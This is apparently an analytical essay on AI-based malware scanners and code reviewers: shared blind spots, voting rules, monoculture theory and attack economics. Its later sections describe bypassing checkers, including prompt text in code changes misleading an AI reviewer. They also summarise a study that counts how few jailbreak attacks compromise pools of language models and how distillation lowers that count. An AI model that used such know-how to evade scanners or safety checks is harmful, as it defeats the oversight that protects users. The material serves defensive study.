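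The most productive combination found 60.4% of the flaws, or about 160, and missed about 105 that others found. Thirty-eight flaws (14.3%) were each found by only one model. Galea Curmi and Wilde rightly take this as evidence that models complement one another. It also means that all the other models missed each of those flaws, and nobody would have known about the flaw if the one model that found it had not taken part.

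The study therefore cannot show how many flaws every model missed, but there is reason to think there were some. All 24 combinations used DeepSec, an open-source scanner from Vercel, which first searches the code for suspicious patterns and then gives the model the files that match. DeepSec selected about 150 files from a larger program, and every model could easily have missed a flaw in the rest.

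Chance also makes the models look more different than they are. A single scan found, on average, between 68% and 91% of the flaws that the same model found in two scans. A third scan by another model might therefore have found some of the flaws that only one model found.

*Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) found much less variety in which flaws different models could repair. It tested 14 models on 15 real flaws and 41 artificial ones created by researchers. Only two of the 56 flaws were fixed by exactly one model. The models tended to succeed on the same easier real flaws and to fail on most of the artificial ones. This is weaker evidence about scanners than the result from Galea Curmi and Wilde, because the models were older and mostly small, and fixing a flaw whose location is known is a different job from finding it.

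Misses are harder to compare than false alarms. A false alarm flags something specific and usually comes with a reason, whereas a miss often leaves nothing to examine, as *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) points out. That study gave models records of computer activity and asked them to find signs of an attack. Most false alarms were not widely shared, and 350 different ones each came from only one or two models.

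Models can agree more when they review code. One project in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a benchmark from the security company Snyk, contains a mock function that looks as if it builds a database query. In all 25 runs on that project, the models reported SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker slip commands into such a query. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* concludes that language models and conventional scanners catch different problems and work best together. Snyk has an interest in that conclusion because it sells a conventional scanner, whose findings served as the benchmark's reference answers.

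Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, also found harmless samples of C code that every general-purpose model in their test flagged as vulnerable. They report that a rival security model they developed classified the samples as harmless. However, four of the six general-purpose models flagged nearly all the C code they were given, so the models may have agreed because they tend to flag C code in general, rather than because they misread the same lines in the same way.

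For a package author, shared false alarms could matter as much as shared misses. If a registry's scanner blocks a legitimate package because its code resembles a textbook attack, an appeal to a second model may well produce the same result.

### When one model family writes and checks the code

Programmers increasingly use language models to write code, and the model that checks the code may belong to the same family as the one that wrote it. Ghanem argues that this should make missed flaws more common. Training that makes a model likely to produce a flawed pattern may also make it likely to accept that pattern in a review.

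Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio makes this claim testable. Its numerator is the share of all the author's code that is flawed and passes review. Its denominator is the share expected if the author's and reviewer's failures were independent, which is the author's flaw rate multiplied by the reviewer's miss rate on flaws from other sources.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 functions, of which 100 contain a flaw, and the reviewing model normally misses 10% of flaws. If the two models' errors were independent, 10 flawed functions would pass review. If 30 pass, the ratio is 0.03 ÷ (0.1 × 0.1) = 3. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a ratio below 1 means the reviewer is better than usual at catching the writing model's flaws. The ratio in the earlier two-scanner example was 8.6.

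To calculate the ratio, a tester needs code with known flaws, some of them written by the model in question and some planted independently. Ghanem recommends a separate figure for each type of flaw, because a reviewer might be independent of the author on memory errors but not on mistakes about who may access what. The tester also has to repeat the measurement whenever either model changes.

Ghanem presents the idea as a hypothesis, and no one has yet tested it across writing, defending and attacking software. He predicts a ratio above 1 for models with a shared background, especially for flaws in what the code means rather than in its form. A ratio indistinguishable from 1 would refute this prediction.

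The existing evidence is indirect. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct solutions. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, which found that at least 62% of the programs were vulnerable and that every model made broadly the same errors.

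The effect may be weaker in practice, because checking a solution is sometimes easier than producing one, and a model told to look for security flaws may catch mistakes it made while working on something else. A human reviewer does not guarantee an independent check. Ghanem expects people who see a model's verdict before forming their own to miss more of the flaws the model missed.

If AI tools also made everyone's programs alike, one blind spot in a checker could leave the same flaw undetected in many projects. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examined this using 61,565 public entries to 285 contests on Kaggle, where programmers compete to solve the same data problem. The entries date from 2019 to mid-2026, covering the years before and after ChatGPT's release.

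Many of these programs set a random seed, an arbitrary number that makes their results repeatable. Programmers already liked to use 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among entries that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT came out to 91.9% in May 2026.

Burtch then compared whole programs in two ways, by counting the words and symbols they shared and by using an AI model to compare what they were meant to do. After ChatGPT's release, entries to the same contest grew more alike in wording but showed no significant change in approach. They converged most in variable names and in routine steps such as loading data and drawing charts. The choice of machine-learning method remained as varied as before.

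This is evidence against the idea that AI leads all programmers to the same solution, but it is only mildly reassuring about security. Burtch suggests that people leave routine details to the model and make the important choices themselves. An insecure default setting or a careless way of reading a file is the sort of detail a programmer might leave to the model. Kaggle also rewards entrants for differing from their rivals, an incentive that is absent when a company needs an ordinary login page. In contests with more AI-written code, the approaches were slightly more alike, although this effect was about half as large as the effect on wording.

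### Missing data and the limits of extra models

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) examined mathematically when training more models can remedy shared errors. They studied how often several models, all trained on a single dataset to make yes-or-no decisions, would all be wrong about the same case.

If k models had independent data and each had a probability q of being wrong about a case, all of them would be wrong with probability qᵏ. For three models with a 5% error rate, that is 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000. If the models share data, that probability depends on where the errors come from.

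Some errors occur because the training data lack a certain kind of example. Suppose a malware technique appears in one in 1,000 malicious packages. A random sample of 1,000 malicious packages has a 37% chance of containing no example of it, since 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. If it contains none, ten models trained on that sample may all miss the technique, because nothing in their data separates it from harmless code. With a sample of 5,000 packages, the chance of having no example falls to about 0.7%.

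Cohen and colleagues prove that extra models cannot always make up for such a gap. For some learning problems, the amount of data needed to reduce the chance of a shared error to γ grows at least in proportion to log(1/γ). This holds for any number of models up to a limit that rises with the required accuracy.

Other errors come from random choices made during training, such as the starting values of a model's parameters. Training again on the same data can help, because different random choices may lead to the right answer. The proof covers training methods whose answer to a given case seldom changes when a fresh sample replaces the data but the random choices stay the same. With these methods, the remaining errors depend mostly on the random choices, which can differ between models.

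More precisely, let s be the chance that the answer changes with the new sample, and let q be below one half. With probability at least 1 − √s, the training data are good enough that the chance that all k models are wrong is at most (2q + √s)ᵏ. If q is 5% and s is 1%, the limit is 20% for one model and 0.8% for three. But training methods with such a small s need a great deal of data, and the researchers conclude that giving each model a separate share is usually more efficient.

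The theorems are about models that learn a single task from labelled examples. A large language model can sometimes use its general knowledge of programming to recognise an attack that is missing from its malware samples. Many security products use models built on a shared pre-trained component, but Cohen and colleagues leave the analysis of such models largely to future work.

For scanner vendors, the origin of the training data matters as well as the number of models. If one company trained its scanner on GitHub's malware advisories and another used the OpenSSF list, both scanners would learn from many of the same npm samples. A company that collected its own samples would have a better chance of catching what the others miss.

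## One strong checker or several weaker ones

Even if a second scanner misses different malware from the first, it has to be accurate to be worth running, and it adds false alarms. A registry may therefore do better with one excellent model than with several mediocre ones. Which is better depends on how accurate the scanners are, how often they miss the same malware, and what the registry does when they disagree.

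### The case for one model

Accuracy is the main argument for a single model. If one vendor's scanner misses 2% of malicious packages and every rival misses 10%, a registry that picks a rival for variety lets through five times as much malware.

A single model is also easier to audit. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that if every employer uses one hiring algorithm, its ranking directly determines who gets a job, which makes bias easier to find and remove. With many algorithms, the result also depends on how their rankings interact. Likewise, testers could check a registry's only scanner against one collection of malware and legitimate packages. If the scanner unfairly blocked penetration-testing tools, they would know which system to correct, and one update would fix the problem for everyone.

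### Three scanners and one decision

A combination rule turns several scanners' verdicts into one decision. Suppose three scanners each miss 10% of harmful packages and raise false alarms on 1% of good ones, and their errors are independent. The table compares three rules with a single scanner that misses 2% and has the same false-alarm rate. The last column assumes a registry that receives 30,000 good packages a day, roughly npm's volume.

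| Rule | Harmful code that passes | Good code blocked | Good packages blocked per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 3.0% | about 890 |
| A majority must approve | 2.8% | 0.03% | about 9 |
| Any one approval suffices | 27.1% | 0.0001% | about one a month |
| Single scanner that misses 2% | 2% | 1% | 300 |

If all three scanners must approve a package, a harmful one gets through only when all three miss it, which happens 0.1³ = 0.1% of the time. The registry also blocks about 3% of good packages (1 − 0.99³), because each one needs three correct verdicts.

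Under the majority rule, a harmful package passes if two or three scanners miss it, which happens 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of the time. That is slightly worse than the single scanner, but the registry blocks about 9 good packages a day instead of 300. The registry could make each scanner stricter, which would reduce the misses but block more good packages.

If code needs approval from only one of the three weak scanners, 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of harmful code passes, nearly three times as much as with one of them alone. Few people would choose this rule deliberately, but it can arise when developers pick their own scanner, much as bond issuers have shopped for the most generous rating agency. Each scanner added to the approved list then gives attackers another chance to get harmful code through.

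The rule also affects how quickly a registry can correct a mistake. When all vendors must approve, the registry starts blocking a new kind of malware as soon as the first vendor learns to recognise it, but a false alarm lasts until every vendor that raises it has corrected its scanner. Relying on a single vendor therefore speeds up the correction of false alarms more than the correction of misses.

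### The break-even correlation

These figures assume that scanners make independent errors, which is unlikely in practice. Suppose a registry is choosing between the scanner that misses 2% of harmful packages and a pair that each miss 10%, where both must approve a package. If r is the correlation between the pair's misses, the joint-miss formula gives a combined miss rate of 0.1² + r × 0.1 × 0.9 = 1% + 9% × r. The pair beats the single scanner only if r is below (2% − 1%) ÷ 9%, or about 0.11.

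More generally, if the single scanner misses a share s and each scanner in the pair misses p, the break-even correlation is:

(s − p²) ÷ (p(1 − p))

Two scanners that each miss 5% would together miss less than a single scanner that misses 2%, as long as the correlation between their errors is below about 0.37. Two that each miss 15% would together miss more than the single scanner even if their errors were independent, since 0.15² is 2.25%. Diversity can therefore make up for a moderate gap in accuracy but not a large one.

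The comparison changes if the registry can afford to add a weak scanner to the strong one. When both must approve, the second scanner can only reduce the number of misses. If their errors were independent, misses would fall from 2% to 0.2%, and with a correlation of 0.2 they would still fall to about 1%. However, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 2%, and the second scan would add cost and delay.

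A mixed rule can avoid most of those extra false alarms. *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble* (2026) describes one for three models. One model reads the code as plain text, another as a tree of its grammar, and the third as a map of the order in which its instructions can run. The system flags the code if the plain-text model does or if both of the others do. If the strong scanner took the plain-text model's role and two independent 10% scanners took the other two, this rule would let through 2% × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.38% of harmful code and block 1.01% of good code. The registry would catch four-fifths of the strong scanner's misses with almost no additional false alarms. Correlated errors would reduce the gain, but the strong scanner could still block anything it recognised.

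### Votes and panels in practice

There is no published value of r for package scanners, so the best available figures come from other tasks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families answer questions about short texts, such as whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.33 to 0.39, depending on the set of questions, which is about three times the break-even figure of 0.11. At a correlation of 0.39, two scanners that each miss 10% would together miss 4.5%, more than twice the strong scanner's miss rate.

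Kohli also calculated how many independent votes the panel was equivalent to. For k models with an average correlation r, the formula is k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r), which gives about 2.2 for nine models at 0.39. Adding more equally correlated models could not raise the figure above 1/r, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote scored 72.0% on one set of questions, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On the other two sets, it scored 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points below the best member.

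These correlations may not hold for malware. Kohli treated the most common answer among 100 people as correct and deliberately included questions on which those people disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable interpretations. The models also got about a third of the questions in the first set wrong, a far higher error rate than a useful scanner could have.

Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tested majority voting more broadly, using every trio from pools of 20 to 30 models. The vote beat the trio's best member in 9.95% of trios on a set of general knowledge and reasoning questions, 4.68% on questions about common misconceptions, and 0.61% on questions that required combining facts from several documents. On average, it scored 2.7 to 7.1 percentage points below the best member. In every trio, at least one of the other models correctly answered a question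 that the best one got wrong, but two weaker models could also outvote the best one when it was right.

This is good evidence for a single strong model, but some trios combined models of very different ability, so a vote was unlikely to help. Kim also identified the best model mostly from the same questions used for the comparison, whereas a registry would have to identify it in advance.

That second qualification helps explain why experiments on voting can seem to disagree. When Ron and colleagues had AI agents write the missile program, majority votes cut failures by about two-thirds compared with the average program. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 made no errors in a million tests. But 27 of the 48 programs were flawless on their own, and 10,296 trios contained at least two of those, enough to outvote the third. Voting protected users against picking a bad program, so it didn't help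 a user who could already identify a flawless one.

*Does Teaming-Up LLMs Improve Secure Code Generation?* (Sabir, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared rules for combining the warnings of four small or older models, using real vulnerabilities. When a warning from any model was enough to flag the code, which is the same as requiring every model to approve it, the group caught 42% of the vulnerabilities, but only 16% of its warnings were right. Under a majority rule, about 51% of the warnings were right, and the published scores imply that the group caught roughly 28% of the vulnerabilities. No rule worked well for some common memory errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. The choice of rule makes little difference if all the models are poor at recognising a type of flaw.

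*MultiVer* (Rajan, 2026) shows the problem more starkly. In its test, four AI agents examined Python code for security, correctness, performance and style, using Claude Opus 4.5 where simpler pattern checks were not enough. When a warning from either the security or the correctness agent was enough to flag the code, the system caught 82.7% of vulnerable samples but also flagged 85% of samples that programmers had already repaired. A weighted vote reduced these figures to 37.7% and 35.3%. Under both rules, the system flagged repaired code about as often as vulnerable code, so changing the rule affected how much code it flagged but did not make it better at telling the two apart.

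Repaired code is an especially hard test because it may differ from the vulnerable version by a single check, so ordinary harmless code might have triggered fewer warnings. Rajan still considers the system unsuitable for blocking code automatically and recommends it for audits in which people examine the warnings.

The second checker can be a conventional tool instead of a language model. Ghanem prefers such tools where they exist, including static analysers, fuzzers (which feed a program unusual inputs until it crashes) and mathematical proofs. These do not share a language model's biases, but each covers only certain kinds of flaw. Rajan cites an earlier study in which the static analyser CodeQL found 10.8% of a set of real Python vulnerabilities and a simpler tool, Bandit, found 5.3%. Even if its misses were independent of the strong scanner's, a tool that catches 10.8% of flaws would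 only reduce the share missed from 2% to about 1.8%.

Sabir and colleagues report a much larger benefit from conventional tools in writing secure code. On one of their two sets of tasks, the best system that combined several models with CodeQL produced code rated secure 97.3% of the time, compared with 70.5% for the best system that used only language models. However, CodeQL also graded the final code, which favoured the systems that had used it to choose and repair their answers.

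### Replacing human reviewers

In many projects the existing second checker is a person. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that AI agents should take over most of this work. The paper, published in June 2026, draws on earlier studies and reports no new experiment. It makes three claims:

- Agents can meet every goal of code review, including finding defects and spreading knowledge within a team, more cheaply and quickly than people.
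- Having people review everything that AI writes will not work, because reviewers cannot keep up and end up approving code that merely looks correct.
- Human review of routine changes now costs more than it is worth. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on it.

The second claim is persuasive about volume, since AI can produce changes faster than people can read them. The first has weaker support. Monperrus relies heavily on SWE-bench, a test in which agents' success rate rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. But SWE-bench measures whether an agent can fix a reported problem, while a reviewer has to notice problems nobody has reported. Monperrus also calls agents' reviews deterministic, meaning that the same code always gets the same verdict. But when Galea Curmi and Wilde repeated their scans, the same model often found different flaws the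 second time.

Monperrus accepts that an agent may silently approve a defect and proposes running several independent agents, which could use different models and instructions, that must agree before a change goes through. Requiring all of them to approve would increase false alarms, although in code review a false alarm usually causes some extra work rather than shutting an author out. Different instructions alone would probably add little. In the experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, rewording the instructions made almost no difference to how often programs failed together.

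The paper also concedes that a model family may miss the kinds of flaw it tends to write, and recommends using specialised models for the security review. It would still require human approval for high-risk changes, new designs, and regulated code for which a named person must take legal responsibility. Monperrus therefore does not propose a single compulsory model, and a project could follow the advice with reviewers from several vendors.

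The value of having people also review routine changes depends on what they catch that the agents missed. If a scanner missed 2% of flaws and a person caught 30% of those, the combined miss rate would fall to 1.4%. That reduction could matter a great deal in a widely used encryption library but very little in a small internal tool.

### A better tool can leave everyone worse off

When many organisations choose scanners separately, each may sensibly adopt the most accurate one, and the group may still end up worse off. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen in a model of hiring (*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, 2021).

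Two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to a firm. The human evaluators put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. In one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, where a ranking becomes less likely with every pair it puts in the wrong order, the results are:

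- If both firms use their own evaluators, the first hire is worth 71.4 on average and the second 52.7. Since each firm is equally likely to go first, each can expect 62.1.
- If both use the algorithm, the first hire is worth 73.6, but the second is worth only 50. Each firm can expect 61.8.
- If only one firm uses the algorithm, it can expect 63.8 and the other firm 61.4.

Each of the two firms does better with the hiring algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it, and both end up slightly worse off than if it had never existed. The loss comes from the second hire, because the second firm has to take the next name on a list whose mistakes have already affected the first choice, instead of evaluating the remaining candidates independently.

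The loss from sharing an algorithm is usually small and does not always occur. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples with two firms, the loss is about 4%, and in another with three firms it is about 0.2%. Under a different standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and in some cases with 15 candidates it helps.

Several of the theorem's assumptions fit hiring but not security checks. Only one firm can hire a given candidate, but any number of people can install the same package. Firms compare candidates with one another, while a scanner can pass or block each package separately. Firms also hire in turn, which has no equivalent when every user relies on the same verdict. The theorem does not show that a shared scanner is worse, because the loss it describes comes from competition for candidates, and users don't compete for packages.

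The model fits the search for vulnerabilities better than it fits gatekeeping. A flaw needs to be found only once, so a second team that searches the same files in the same order adds little. Only the model's general lesson applies to gatekeepers, which is that each party may ignore the harm its choice does to others. For example, a project that adopts the most popular scanner has little reason to consider how much it increases that scanner's appeal as a target.

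Later work limits how bad the hiring result can get. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that when firms choose their sources of advice freely, the total value of their hires is at least half of the best achievable. If it were less than half, enough good candidates would remain that some firm would gain by changing its source. The researchers find this reassuring. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) finds that results can improve drastically when firms use a shared ranking strategically instead of just following it.

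Neither result is very reassuring about a compulsory scanner. The guarantee of one half requires that no candidate have negative value, but malware does harm. It also requires each source to be more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly, but attackers design malware to look safer than it is. Both results also depend on firms being free to seek other advice or depart from the ranking, which a compulsory verdict prevents.

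### Hedden and Raghavan's defence

Hedden and Raghavan consider three objections to monoculture, mostly in hiring. They reject two and partly accept the third.

The first objection is that a shared algorithm could shut some people out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs stays the same. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people are left without work whether or not the firms share an algorithm. This reply does not apply to packages, because a registry has no fixed number of places. If three registries used independent scanners that each blocked 1% of good packages, all three would block only one good package in a million. If they shared one such scanner, all three would block one in a hundred. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that sharing an algorithm can exclude more people where places are not limited, and give film awards as an example.

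The second objection is about people's control over their own results. A single algorithm might leave people no way to improve their chances, or it might encourage them to game it by raising their scores without becoming better candidates. Hedden and Raghavan find considerations on both sides and do not think these favour having many algorithms. Gaming matters much more for a scanner than in hiring, because malware authors routinely try to avoid detection.

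They take the third objection, about information, more seriously. If the shared algorithm is no better than its rivals, using several algorithms brings more information to the group's decisions. In their simulations, firms with independent estimates of 1,000 candidates hired better people than firms that shared one equally accurate estimate.

Using several algorithms can also help people discover their mistakes. Hedden and Raghavan examine a case in which people repeatedly choose between two options and always take the one that has done better so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, everyone who shares those records may abandon it and never learn that it was better. Groups that keep separate records are less likely to all make that mistake. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a monoculture is more likely to misidentify the better option.

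A registry's scanner could have a similar problem. If the scanner blocks a harmless package, nobody installs the package and finds it safe, so the vendor may learn of the error only through an appeal. With several gatekeepers, safe use of the package elsewhere could reveal the error. Hedden and Raghavan think the argument is strongest where one person's choice does not take the option away from others, which is true of packages.

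One answer is an ensemble, a single system that combines the estimates of many algorithms. In the hiring simulations, an ensemble that averaged all the firms' estimates did best, narrowly ahead of firms that each used their own estimate. But Hedden and Raghavan doubt that ensembles are always practical, because somebody has to pay for the separate data collection and model building. Competition could help, since a firm with new information can find good candidates that the others overlook. A compulsory check weakens the incentive to seek new information, because a better rival cannot replace the required scanner.

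### An ensemble run by one vendor

A security vendor could combine several models and sell them as one product. This could reduce shared blind spots, but customers would have to trust the vendor's claim that it does or have an outsider measure the correlation between the models' misses.

The ensemble would help much less with outages. If a vendor's service is unavailable 0.1% of the time and its models all go down together, adding more of them does not change that figure. With three vendors whose outages were independent, and a rule requiring two approvals, fewer than two services would be available only about 0.0003% of the time. If all three had to approve, an outage at any of them would hold up new packages, which would happen about 0.3% of the time. Requiring every approval therefore stops the most malware but also interrupts the registry most often, unless the registry may proceed when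 a verdict is missing.

An ensemble would not reduce the vendor's power either, because the vendor would still set the price and decide which models to include, how much weight each one gets and how strict the final decision is. A registry could keep those decisions by buying verdicts from several vendors and combining them under a published rule. It could then replace one vendor without replacing the whole check, although package authors would still depend on the registry.

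## Evasion: one bypass that works everywhere

A scanner that misses 2% of malicious packages may miss far more once attackers have studied it. A bypass is an input, or a way of making inputs, that causes a checker to pass what it should block. It takes effort to develop, but an attacker can then use it against everyone who relies on that checker. AI checkers have this weakness too, since text in a submitted change can mislead a language model reviewing the code.

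### What a bypass costs and earns

Suppose a bypass costs C to develop, N targets rely on the same checker, and the attacker gains g from each of them. The bypass pays if:

N·g > C

If the targets are split evenly among k checkers with different weaknesses, each bypass works on only N/k of them, so it is profitable only if N·g/k is greater than C.

For example, an attacker might want to steal passwords from 100,000 developers and sell them for $2 per victim, using bypasses that cost $50,000 each:

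| Checkers | Return on each bypass | Profit on each bypass | Profit from defeating all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| 2 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| 4 | $50,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 5 | $40,000 | −$10,000 | −$50,000 |

A second checker cuts the attacker's profit by a third but doesn't prevent the attack. Diversity makes the attack unprofitable only when the number of checkers exceeds N·g/C, which is four in this example. A single vendor could achieve the same with a checker that costs more than $200,000 to bypass.

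Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) use almost the same formula in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* to explain why criminals concentrate on popular software. An attack on a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to develop than an attack on one with 10 million, but not 1,000 times cheaper. They expect AI to weaken this preference by making attacks cheaper to develop. If a bypass cost $5,000 instead of $50,000, it would take more than 40 different checkers to make the attack in the example unprofitable.

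Earlier language models were worse than human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but models have improved greatly since. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) cites a RAND study in which developing a working exploit took a median of 22 days, and warns that AI may quickly change this.

The formula for k checkers assumes that each target relies on only one of them. A registry could instead require all k to approve every package. The attacker would then have to pay about k·C before reaching any target. The break-even point is the same, but an attacker who can afford only one bypass reaches no targets instead of a share of them.

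N is also much smaller than the number of people who use a registry, because getting malware past a scanner does not make anyone install it. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) describes 219 malicious packages found on PyPI, the main registry for Python. Together they had 39,420 downloads in three months, or about 180 each. An attacker who takes over a popular package can do far more damage. The npm package event-stream had 2 million downloads a week when attackers altered it to steal Bitcoin wallet keys, according to *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026).

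### The Mac as a test of the economics

Apple's computers long seemed to show that a less popular product is safer. In Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack*, security researcher Tikkanen explains that breaking into a Mac took about as much effort as breaking into a Windows PC. But criminals could buy ready-made malware for Windows, while anyone who attacked Macs had to build their own tools. Popularity therefore gave attackers more targets and also spared them the work of building tools.

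In 2008 Adam O'Donnell used game theory to predict when this protection would end. He assumed that Windows users had antivirus software that caught 80% of new malware and that Mac users had none. If f is the share of computers not made by Apple and v is the value of capturing one, MacSurfer gives his break-even equation as:

(1 − 0.8)·f·v = (1 − f)·v

The solution is f ≈ 83%, so Macs would become worth attacking once they made up about a sixth of all computers. In April 2012, malware called Flashback infected around 700,000 Macs, although Macs had only about 11% of the market, according to ;login:'s *Musings* (2012).

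The prediction may have failed because the equation leaves out development costs. Flashback exploited a Java flaw already fixed on other systems, which probably made it cheaper to develop. The result is also sensitive to the assumed detection rate of antivirus software. If that software had caught 88% of new malware on Windows instead of 80%, the break-even share for Macs would have been 11%. Users of an unpopular scanner would therefore be unwise to count on attackers ignoring it.

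### Testing against the checker

Attackers can develop a bypass more easily if they can test it before using it. From at least 2009 to 2016, a service called Scan4you let criminals check whether antivirus products would detect their malware. It had thousands of users, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*. One user tested malware that was later used to steal about 40 million payment card numbers from American shops. The developer of Citadel, another malware program, built Scan4you into the toolkit used to create Citadel, which infected over 11 million computers.

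Legitimate scanning services share the files they receive with antivirus companies. Scan4you promised its customers that it would not, so they could keep testing without alerting the defenders.

The practice continued after Scan4you ended. In May 2025 American and Dutch authorities took down AVCheck and three related sites, according to The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware*. AVCheck had let criminals test their code against the major antivirus products for more than a decade, according to Uren (2025). Having many antivirus vendors did not prevent this, because one service could test against all of them. Defeating k checkers may therefore take much less than k times the effort of defeating one.

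A compulsory public checker gives attackers another way to test malware, because it has to judge whatever anyone submits. On npm, an attacker can upload a package and see whether it becomes available. At five minutes per verdict, one account could in theory make 288 attempts a day. But each attempt gives GitHub a copy of the malware, and the attacker may lose the account, so criminals were much better off with Scan4you.

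That advantage depends on attackers being unable to test elsewhere. If a registry used a model that its vendor also sold to the public, an attacker could test malware on that model without sending it to the registry. OpenSourceMalware wants GitHub to name its scanning engine and give researchers an approved way to test what it detects. Both steps would make the scanner easier to audit, but naming the engine could also tell attackers which product to test against.

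### How many attacks break a pool of models

To estimate what it would cost to defeat several vendors, an attacker needs to know how many different bypasses that would take. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a measure of this. Older measures ask how often attacks succeed against each model separately, or how many models a single attack can defeat. Systemic adversarial robustness (SAR) falls between the two. For a pool of M models, it is:

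SAR = (fewest distinct attacks that together compromise a set share of the models) ÷ M

A model counts as compromised if at least one of the attacks works on it. If one attack breaks all eight models in a pool, SAR is 1/8. If every model needs its own attack, SAR is 1. SAR is also defined as 1 if no set of attacks can compromise the required share of models. A low SAR indicates that the models share weaknesses, even if each one is hard to break.

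Finding the smallest number of attacks is a version of the set cover problem in computer science. Each attack "covers" the models it breaks, and the task is to cover enough models with as few attacks as possible. No known method solves every large case quickly, so the researchers estimate the answer with a greedy procedure:

1. Search for one attack that breaks as many models as possible.
2. Set aside the models it breaks.
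3. Search again using only the models that remain, and stop when the total reaches the required share.

If a joint search breaks nothing, the procedure tries one model alone and drops it if that also fails.

The greedy procedure can choose more attacks than necessary. Suppose attack A breaks models 1, 2, 4 and 5, attack B breaks 1, 2 and 3, and attack C breaks 4, 5 and 6. The procedure starts with A because it breaks the most models, then adds B to break model 3 and C to break model 6, using three attacks when B and C alone would have broken all six models.

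Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues prove a limit on this waste. If k* is the smallest number of attacks that can break τ models, the procedure uses at most (1 + ln τ ÷ α)·k* attacks. This holds when each attack the search finds breaks at least α times as many models as the best possible attack would. With a perfect search (α = 1), the limit is about 2.8 times the minimum for six models and 3.1 times for eight. Nobody can observe α in practice. The procedure's count can be higher than the minimum but not lower, so a more skilful attacker may need fewer attacks.

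The researchers first tried the measure on small programs that recognise handwritten digits. Defeating a pool of 20 programs with varied designs and training took more distinct attacks than defeating less varied pools. They then trained 20 varied programs on 240,000 images labelled by one "teacher" model. The number of attacks needed to defeat 85% of the pool fell substantially, although attacks on individual programs succeeded about as often as before.

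They next tested language models on 100 harmful requests, looking for altered versions that would make the models comply. One pool had six models, five from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family. The other had eight models from five developers. The researchers compared the original models with versions trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and then with versions trained further on those of Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows the average number of attacks needed:

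| Models to compromise | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |
| Half of the six | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| All eight | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |
| Half of the eight | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |

Over both rounds of training, the number of attacks needed to break every model fell by 47% in the six-model pool and 29% in the eight-model pool. The second teacher accounted for most of the drop in the six-model pool and the first for most of it in the eight-model pool, so neither teacher was consistently worse.

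Part of the fall could be due to each model becoming easier to break. The researchers examined this in a third pool of ten small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. At 85% coverage, SAR fell by 15.0%, while the models' average individual robustness fell by 5.3%. Individual weakening seems to explain only part of the change.

The experiment does not establish that sharing a teacher caused the rest, because further training of any kind might have weakened the models' defences. Ruling that out would require a comparison with similar models trained on different teachers. The six original models had also received no safety training, so they are poor stand-ins for finished products.

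Malware screening differs from this test in other ways. The models were open, so the researchers could guide their search with the models' internal probabilities, which an attacker couldn't see in a proprietary scanner. The models also had to refuse harmful requests, whereas a scanner has to recognise harmful code. A malicious package must still work after the attacker alters it, which might make a shared bypass harder to find.

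Even so, the results give reason to doubt that scanners from different vendors would have different weaknesses. The eight models came from five AI developers, yet after both rounds of training, it took an average of 1.40 attacks to break half of them. Suppose eight scanners followed the same pattern and each guarded 12,500 of the developers in the earlier example. Breaking half of the scanners would bring in $100,000. At $50,000 per bypass, the attack would cost about $102,000 with the original models and $70,000 after the shared training, so it would become profitable even though the number of vendors hadn't changed.

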